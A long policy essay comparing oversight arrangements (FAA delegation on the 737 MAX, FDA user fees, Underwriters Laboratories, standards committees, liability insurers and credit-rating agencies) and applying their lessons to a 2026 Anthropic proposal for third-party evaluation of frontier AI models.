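The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's managers also handled communication between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, who had been getting more questions than they could handle. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that this arrangement stopped representatives from freely raising concerns.

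The safety record of American airlines supports delegation, but mainly its older form. From 2010 to 2018 these airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in the whole period. Most of the airliners in service then had designs that regulators approved before the 2005 system took full effect.

### The flight-control software

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots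 corrected it.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, activated only once, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Boeing also had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA required that training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, and Southwest had ordered 200, with options on 191 more.

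| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to react to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | No sign that anyone told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, fearing "greater certification and training impact" if they call it new | Engineers don't single it out for detailed review |
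| March 2016 | Managers approve a stronger MCAS that also works at lower speeds; hours later, the company asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | An official agrees, unaware of the stronger version |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, which colleagues discount | Nobody passes the concerns on |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | The company submits two safety assessments that cover MCAS | The agency hands final approval of both to Boeing's representatives |

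The simulator result was probably the most important fact that the FAA lacked. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, but a pilot took longer in the simulator. Boeing recorded the slower reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its representatives knew about it, but no rule required them to tell the FAA.

The redesign mattered almost as much. The original MCAS could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and the stronger version by 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed after making it stronger. Its chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the House committee's staff that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

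On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots, whose manual didn't mention MCAS, tried to counter it until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, the same aircraft had the same problem, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the tail surface. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off for much the same reason, killing 157.

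We can't blame delegation for the FAA's decisions between the two crashes. By then it knew about MCAS, and its own analysts had estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

### What the congressional investigation found

The House committee published its findings in September 2020, after 18 months of work that drew on some 600,000 pages of records. It blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of it rests on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

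Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The House committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information, but the international panel found that the information went to disconnected groups within the FAA and that the certification documents left out key details, including the limits of MCAS's control over the aircraft. A company can therefore disclose a system truthfully without giving its regulator a clear idea of what the system does.

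The committee also conceded that the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the rules were inadequate, and enforcing them more strictly wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a survey of the FAA's own safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49% of respondents thought that nobody would act on safety concerns, although only a quarter of the staff replied and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about the MAX's rudder cable. These cases are the best evidence of capture, because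 the managers who gave way worked for the government.

A panel appointed by the transportation secretary defended the certification system in January 2020, and nobody has proposed a realistic way to eliminate delegation. If the FAA had kept every certification task on the MAX, its 24 engineers would have had to check all the work while also overseeing Boeing's other aircraft.

### The reform law and the door plug

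Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each company engineer who acts on its behalf and provide advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with these engineers risk fines. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

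These are sensible responses to what went wrong with MCAS, but they depend partly on Boeing's culture. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its representatives had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

The MAX had another accident on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair, and nobody had recorded its removal or put the bolts back. The Board mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but it also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts.

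The door plug failure suggests that penalties hadn't made Boeing careful, though it isn't evidence that the new rules on design approval have failed, because it came from a manufacturing error. In 2015 Boeing had agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA investigations, many of them about known problems that it hadn't corrected, and it risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The House committee compared these sums with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. Boeing could easily afford the penalties, as large brokerages can easily afford FINRA's fines.

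Boeing still does much of the FAA's work. Its engineers help certify its designs, and in 2025 the FAA renewed the company's authorisation for three years. The agency has been stricter about airworthiness certificates, the final approval that each finished aircraft needs. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely, which is reasonable given the door plug failure.

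### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

The FDA doesn't test drugs itself. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians, explains that the agency reviews full reports of clinical studies. The manufacturer runs or pays for those studies.

By the 1980s these reviews often took more than two years, which angered both companies and patients. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which created user fees, charges set by law that regulated firms pay to fund their regulator. A company pays one fee when it applies for approval and a yearly fee for drugs already on the market. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application that includes clinical data is about $4.7 million. Industry fees now cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs.

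In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For entirely new drugs, these periods start after a 60-day check of the application. The FDA can miss a deadline, and a rejection counts as a decision.

Congress has to renew the law every five years, so the FDA and the industry regularly negotiate the fees and deadlines before sending Congress their agreement. This gives companies influence over how the agency works, but much less over any particular decision. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient regulator. Fees set by law are therefore much safer than letting a company choose and pay its own assessor.

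Approvals became faster, which saves lives when the drugs work. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* covers 1980 to 2022 and reports that the average number of priority-review approvals more than doubled after the 1992 law. More than one in ten new drugs since then have won accelerated approval, which relies on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. Other laws and regulations also encouraged speed, so these changes can't be attributed to the fees alone.

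### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn to study the effect of the deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

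| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means, for example, that if 2 in 100 of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10 in 100 of the deadline drugs would be. Few drugs had these problems, so the intervals are very wide and the true effect could be small or very large.

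FDA officials replied in the same journal that they couldn't reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected some of their data and maintained that the pattern held. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, treats the finding as suggesting a potential link between deadlines and the quality of decisions. That caution seems right, because difficult applications may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause problems later, which could produce the same pattern without any haste. Even if haste was the cause, the study is stronger evidence against tight deadlines than against fees, since Congress could have imposed either without the other.

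There is stronger evidence of harm from the FDA's dependence on companies for data. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examined 15 drugs and one device with very serious side effects. It concluded that, for ten of the drugs and the device, the FDA had overlooked the danger during review or the manufacturer had hidden it. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about such reactions. In another case, lawyers discovered in 2010 that a manufacturer's 1993 report had identified tissue scarring in mice given its dye for medical scans. The study selected these products because they had caused serious harm, so it can't show how often companies hide such data. But it does show that the FDA can miss a danger for the same reason the FAA did.

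Industry money doesn't protect the FDA from government cuts, either. In April 2025 the agency cut about 3,500 jobs, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. The division that answers safety questions from doctors and the public lost between 75% and 90% of its staff.

### Public trust in the two agencies

Trust in the FDA has fallen after at least one safety failure. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had raised users' risk of heart attack. Harris polls found that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good job of ensuring that new drugs were safe and effective fell from just over half in 2004 to little more than a third in 2006.

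A more recent fall in trust is harder to interpret. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 65% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the FDA's health recommendations in June 2023, but only 53% did in January 2025. The decline followed years of political argument over Covid vaccines, and there was no drug scandal on the scale of Vioxx between those dates, so it may reflect politics more than how well the FDA reviews drugs.

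Pollsters have asked less about the FAA. In AP-NORC polls, 71% of Americans considered air travel safe in early 2024, soon after the door-plug accident, and 64% did in February 2025, after a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people. These questions were about flying in general, so they are only indirect evidence of trust in the agency.

Foreign regulators' behaviour is more informative because they had the expertise to judge the FAA's work. They normally rely heavily on the authority that certified an aircraft, but they stopped relying on the FAA once they had good reason to. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the European regulator later did its own review before letting the aircraft return to service.

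### Anthropic's aviation-style proposal

In June 2026, the same month that Google proposed its industry-run FARO, Anthropic published a plan for government regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models now resemble cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. His FAA-style rules would require testing by a qualified third party and let the government block or reverse releases. He also asked for faster drug approvals, because he expects AI to produce more and better medicines, and warned regulators against "excessive skepticism".

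The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) gives the details, though it does not mention aviation. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

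Each company would publish a safety framework, a document about every significantly more capable model it releases, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would tell a government agency about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months after the law is enacted, it would have to bring in an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models, ask questions, and publish a review saying whether it agrees with the company's conclusions. The public would learn far less under Google's plan, which would keep audits confidential.

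The agency could step in if a company skipped these duties, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggests fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It offers these as options for lawmakers, who it says could start with something milder. The plan still goes well beyond the one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

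### How the plan would handle another 737 MAX

Anthropic's plan deals best with information that a company keeps to itself. Boeing had no duty to share the 10-second simulator test. But under Anthropic's plan, a company's risk report would have to give "a representative picture" of what it knows about its models' dangerous abilities, and intentionally misleading statements about required disclosures would be illegal. Employees would be able to take concerns to the agency without retaliation, whereas Boeing's representatives had to go through their managers.

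Using outside evaluators is also an improvement on using the company's own employees, but the company could still choose and pay its evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop for a lenient evaluator and suggests pooled funding, government ratings and random assignment, though it doesn't make any of these compulsory.

The plan does less to prevent relabelling. Boeing's staff avoided calling MCAS new because new systems attract scrutiny. Under the plan, an AI company would have to publish a document about a release only if the model was "materially more capable" than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. The company would make that judgement first and, like Boeing, would have a commercial reason to call a new model an update. The next six-monthly report should cover the model anyway, but by then millions of people might have used it for months. The agency or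 the evaluator should decide what counts as a material change.

The comparison with aviation is least accurate on timing. An aircraft can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, but Anthropic's framework doesn't make a company wait for an evaluator's approval before releasing a model. The evaluator reviews the company's most recent risk report, which may predate the release. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017 that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features in an aircraft. Anthropic's plan would rely on similar checks after release, unless lawmakers added the approval step that Amodei's comparison implies.

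Anthropic also offers an option that would make the agency weaker than the FAA. To prevent political abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, and the agency's engineers spotted the mistake, the agency could not act until the company or an evaluator agreed with them. The FAA acted late on the MAX, but it could ground the plane on its own judgement.

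Political abuse is a danger, but another of Anthropic's options would guard against it with fewer drawbacks. The agency would have to go to court to impose a penalty. In an emergency it could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would lapse if a court didn't uphold it. The agency would need engineers who could recognise an emergency, and Anthropic describes in-house expertise only as an ideal. Government AI institutes already rely on companies for access to models. If the new agency also relied on companies for expertise, it could end up like the FAA office that had 24 engineers to oversee Boeing.

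## Underwriters Laboratories and the committees that write technical standards

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American tester, to check their products, yet the public has trusted its label for more than a century. UL earned that trust while it was controlled by fire insurers, who lost money when a dangerous product burned down a building. Committees write most technical standards, and they rely on rules of procedure to stop any one interest from taking over. AI already has such committees but no real equivalent of the fire insurers.

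### How fire insurers came to own a laboratory

In the 1890s electric light was new and American cities burned easily. Crawford and Goh's *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (2025) recounts that insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, which had miles of wiring. Instead they hired a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the fair. The next year two regional insurers' organisations helped Merrill open a laboratory above a fire patrol station with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, and the insurers' national association soon became its main backer.

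The insurers had good reason to spend the money. The San Francisco earthquake and fires of 1906 wiped out all the underwriting profit they had made since 1860.

UL began labelling products in 1906, partly because of the 1903 fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, where the extinguishers were useless. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill later said that their maker had put ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tin tube and charged $3 for it.

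### From sample to label

Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923) describes how a product got UL's label. UL held the copyright, so this is UL's own account. For a new electrical switch, for example, UL's engineers first criticised the design, and the company made changes. The engineers then tried to break the switch, in one case by operating a batch 6,000 times. Competing products had to meet the same standard. A council of outside experts reviewed the engineers' report and had to agree before UL approved anything.

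An engineer then visited the factory, and UL wrote a handbook listing exactly what the local inspector should check. The company got its first labels only after the inspector had examined the first batch. Inspectors came back regularly, sometimes unannounced, and the company couldn't change the design, even to improve it, without consulting UL.

Merrill thought these visits were essential. In a 1914 speech, reproduced in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), he said that testing one sample was not enough. By then 60% of UL's work took place outside its laboratories, and its inspectors covered about 1,000 factories. In some industries UL also collected and retested labelled goods that people had been using, sometimes for years.

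Brearley describes a manufacturer with twelve plants under the label service who thought UL's visits were unnecessary because his own requirements were stricter. UL found that some plants were ignoring his test methods and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective products. Correcting all the problems took three years.

UL's rule on design changes would help with the outdated AI certificates that worry Nguyen and colleagues, but it would be hard to copy exactly because AI companies update their products far more often than a 1920s switch maker did. A workable version might list the changes that require a new test and let the evaluator check the company's update records.

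### Why the insurers wanted honest tests

Insurers used UL's findings to set premiums, and buyers soon relied on them too. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, electrical dealers bid $10 a hundred for receptacles that the auctioneer said were approved. When the buyer discovered that UL hadn't listed them, the auctioneer resold them for only $4 a hundred. Cities later wrote UL standards into their building codes, and retailers such as J. C. Penney put private safety standards into their purchase orders, according to Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990). The label was legally voluntary, but electrical appliances were very hard to sell without it.

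In the tax case *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943), Judge Minton noted that 13 of UL's 15 trustees were officers of fire-insurance companies. He also noted that nearly all its income came from manufacturers, who owed the fee whether or not their product passed. The manufacturers therefore paid for the tests but did not choose the trustees, whose companies would have to pay for the fires if the tests were too easy.

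The court rejected UL's claim to be a charity for tax purposes, finding that its founders wanted "financial gain and business advantage" and that any public benefit was incidental. But if a tester loses money by being wrong, its self-interest is a fairly good reason to trust it. Insurers also had a reason to avoid needlessly strict tests, because they wanted accurate estimates of risk, and a test that no sprinkler could pass would have left them with more fires.

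Under this arrangement, insurers had much less reason to care about harms they didn't insure, and UL didn't publicize which products failed. A shopper could avoid a switch with no label. This would work less well for frontier AI, because there are only a few leading models and a missing label might mean either that a model had failed or that nobody had tested it.

It is hard to measure how many fires UL prevented. Crawford and Goh report that the number of American homes affected by fire fell by 54% between 1980 and 2023, and they give much of the credit to building codes, materials and safety standards that grew out of the insurers' early work. But UL was already 86 years old by then, and other things changed after 1980, including the spread of smoke alarms.

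### UL becomes a commercial company

UL was a nonprofit for most of its history. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, whose shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. The company made a profit of $276 million on revenue of $2.68 billion in 2023. Two nonprofits control it, one that does research and one that writes standards.

The split between UL's nonprofits and UL Solutions only partly separates the people who write the standards from those who earn fees by testing against them. The nonprofits have a stake in UL Solutions, which also has outside shareholders who want it to attract more manufacturers. Manufacturers can choose among several competing laboratories approved by the federal workplace safety agency, and they may choose an easy one, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies.

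None of this shows that UL's tests have become easier, and its shareholders would lose a lot of money if its reputation were damaged. The insurers' loss of control may matter more than UL's change to a for-profit company. UL was already making large profits from manufacturers' fees in the 1930s, but insurers elected its trustees then. By 1990, Cheit described it as an organisation with no members, which suggests that insurers no longer elected the trustees.

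### How a committee writes a standard

UL's own engineers wrote its standards in Cheit's day. Most other safety standards come from committees of volunteers, many of whom work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, approves standards that other organisations write, provided those organisations follow its procedural rules.

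An organisation that wants ANSI's approval must announce the project and say whom it will affect. The government's standards institute, NIST, sometimes writes standards under these rules. NIST's procedures (2025) give outsiders with a direct interest 30 days to ask questions about a new project, and NIST must answer in writing within 30 days after that. The public can then comment on the draft, and the committee must consider the objections. Anyone who thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal, first to the organisation and then to ANSI.

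The committee must also balance the interests of its members. ANSI's traditional yardstick for a safety standard is that no interest category should hold more than a third of the seats. A committee of twelve could meet it with four people from manufacturers, four from businesses that buy the product, four consultants, and no consumers. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply it very differently.

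These rules make it harder for a company to use a standard against its competitors. Cheit describes an antitrust case in which this happened, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had to pay $9.5 million over a blatantly anticompetitive interpretation of its boiler code. The society argued unsuccessfully that it wasn't responsible for volunteers who had acted in bad faith.

The rules do much less to prevent a weak standard that everyone on the committee likes. In August 2026 the Academy Standards Board (2026), which writes forensic science standards, answered an appeal alleging that one group dominated its committee on document examination. The Board denied this and said an appeal can consider only whether it followed its procedures, not the technical content of the standard.

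Private standards aren't always weak, though. Cheit compared four pairs of safety standards, each with one government standard and one private one. The government standards were generally stricter, sometimes excessively so, but the private ones were occasionally strict too. Private bodies also kept revising their standards, which would suit AI well, while agencies tended to write one after a disaster and leave it alone.

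Cheit also found that private bodies were reluctant to deal with consumers' misuse of products, apparently because they worried about legal liability. Misuse is one of the main worries about frontier AI, so an AI standards body would have to do well at something that private bodies have tended to avoid.

### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, including some used in health care and the courts, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave this work to a joint committee called JTC 21. When a standard is finished, the European Commission checks it against the Act. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This means that authorities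 assume a company has met the legal duties the standard covers unless there is evidence that it hasn't. (General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.)

JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). Another 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*, a summary of the same research. The 143 members are fewer than half of the ITU's total, so the shares for the whole committee could be different.

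The Observatory complained to the Commission that there was no list of participants and no minutes. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission said that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that all participants must respect. The Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who raised the matter with the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

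Individual experts draft the text, but national standards bodies vote on it, so the 55% figure doesn't mean that companies control the result. Companies also employ many of the people who know how AI systems work. Still, a long technical draft is hard to change at the voting stage, so whoever can afford to attend the drafting meetings has an advantage.

Civil society groups often can't afford to take part in standards committees. The Observatory points to high fees and practical obstacles, and the work can take years. A large company can treat an employee's time as a business expense, but a small charity would have to raise the money. EU law allows subsidies for a few Europe-wide organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Others have a cheaper way to contribute, but it comes later. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that drafts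 are confidential while the committee works on them, but any interested party in a member country can comment at the public enquiry stage without joining a national standards body.

Critics also doubt that technical committees should do this job at all. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), also from the Observatory, says that the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards for fundamental rights and fairness. Engineers can measure whether a machine guard keeps fingers away from a blade. But if a hiring system rejects good applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, how large a gap to allow is partly a political question. Even how to measure bias is unsettled. In his slides, James Davenport, who leads JTC 21's working group on data, listed ways of measuring it with the note "help welcomed" (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). He also asked outside experts to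 join through their national bodies, which counts against the idea that the committee is trying to keep people out.

The standards are late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts already working on them to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called these measures exceptional and temporary, and they kept the public enquiry. The law firm CMS reports that critics, including some of the drafters, said a smaller group would weaken the principle of consensus.

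The committee has a reasonable defence. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about the standards, points out that JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. It also has to write standards in areas with no established practice. A narrower committee would probably have finished sooner, but it would have strengthened the Observatory's case.

At least one standard is ready. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on how AI companies should manage quality, on 12 July 2026, effective 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The target for the others was the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must also review and list each standard before it gives companies the presumption of conformity. Foxxelabs' *EU AI Act August 2026 Deadline at Risk* reports that in November 2025 the Commission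 proposed delaying the compliance dates for the high-risk rules.

### Who loses money if an AI test is too lenient?

Liability insurers are the closest thing AI has to the fire insurers, because they may have to pay when a customer's AI system harms someone. So far, many have tried to avoid that risk. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that insurers are also narrowing AI coverage in policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and directors' liability, and warns that a business could have no policy that fully covers an AI failure.

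Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They are more afraid that a fault in a widely used model would produce thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

This can't be the whole explanation, because fire insurers also faced thousands of claims at once when a city burned. After the Baltimore fire of 1904, their national association inspected the fire risks of 55 large cities. Within 18 months of its first report, 43 cities had spent a total of $5 million on better fire defences. But a fire insurer couldn't exclude fire and stay in business, whereas a general liability insurer can exclude AI and keep selling other cover. Fire insurance also usually pays for an accidental fire whoever caused it, while liability insurance pays only if the customer may be legally responsible. A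 liability insurer therefore has less to lose from a lenient test when the law on AI harm is unclear.

Insurers may yet return to covering AI. Some have begun to look at a company's AI practices before offering coverage, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Ross (2026) reports that Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's of London, sells AI coverage and helps its customers reduce their risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that lower premiums for careful companies could turn good practices into industry standards. Something similar happened with cyber risk, though Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) notes that insurers took years to work out what their policies covered and are still settling some of the questions.

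But most of this insurance covers businesses that use AI, not the companies that build frontier models. An insurer covering a bank's chatbot has reason to care whether the chatbot gives customers false information, but little reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Policies also limit what the insurer pays, so its losses stop growing once a disaster exceeds that limit. Even a large AI insurance market would therefore give insurers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

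For more ordinary harms, car insurance offers a better model than UL. In 1959 three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Insurers still fund it, so its crash tests don't depend on fees from car makers. Its bumper tests in 1969 led to the first federal bumper standards. A similar institute for AI could supply some of the non-industry money that Nguyen and colleagues want for writing standards, but insurers would have little reason to fund it while they exclude AI from their policies.

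## Credit ratings, pollution audits and the question of who pays the assessor

In most markets for outside checks, a firm chooses and pays its own assessor. In the bond market this is called issuer-pays, because the company or bank that issues a bond pays for its rating. Evidence from bond ratings and from a large experiment in India suggests that this arrangement makes assessors more lenient. The experiment also tested a remedy that worked, but the remedy changed much more than who paid.

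### How a bank could shop for a rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale that runs from triple-A down to "junk". Three American agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issued about 98% of ratings, according to one estimate in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

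Before 2008, the credit rating agencies' most lucrative new business was rating bundles of home loans. A bank would buy thousands of mortgages, pool them, and sell slices of the pool, with the safest slice first in line for the homeowners' payments. The bank wanted as much of the pool as possible rated triple-A. It could show the pool to more than one agency, learn what rating each was likely to give, and hire only the agency whose rating it preferred, so a strict agency could do the preliminary work and lose the fee.

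Goldman Sachs put together one of these pools in the summer of 2006 from $338 million of second mortgages to riskier borrowers. Moody's and S&P both rated its safest slice triple-A on 17 August. According to The New York Times (2008), Moody's warned of a possible downgrade eight months later, then cut the slice to the lowest investment grade on 16 August 2007 and to junk that December.

Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to figures from the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (ThinkAdvisor, *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing*, 2010). *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of mortgage pools and similar products in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of them had been rated triple-A.

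### What the inquiries found

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, called the credit rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It used Moody's as its case study and blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, faulty computer models, too few staff despite record profits, and a lack of meaningful public oversight. Four commissioners dissented from the report.

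Froeba (2010), a former Moody's executive, told the commission that analysts had lost their jobs for identifying risks and describing them accurately. Froeba's main example, taken from a Wall Street Journal article, was a managing director who quadrupled Moody's share of the mortgage-security market by firing or transferring nearly all the analysts in the group and bringing in people willing to use a new rating method. Internal documents described the agencies as "beholden" to the investment banks, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Yielding to Wall Street, raters ‘drink the Kool-Aid’*. The three agencies' combined revenue doubled in five years, to over $6 billion in 2007.

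The agencies blamed the housing market. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the chief executive of Moody's said the 2006 securities would have held up if the economy hadn't deteriorated in an unprecedented way. This can't be dismissed, because many other people also failed to foresee the crash. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that analysts at both Moody's and S&P had known about the growing risks in the mortgage market. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and fell further when they were. Shopping would produce that pattern, because a bank that got one good rating had no reason to pay for another. The housing crash alone wouldn't, since it hit slices with one rating and slices with several, although those with one might have been riskier for other reasons. Benmelech and Dlugosz call this evidence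 suggestive.

The law added to the pressure by requiring many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so buyers wanted high ratings too. A statute also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from reviewing the substance of the agencies' methods.

### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

The 2008 crisis had many causes, so an earlier episode offers better evidence on whether it matters who pays. Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both agencies often rated the same bond. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978.

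Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. S&P's ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why the gap closed, because Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had simply been correcting ratings that were too strict, its ratings of the other bonds should have risen too.

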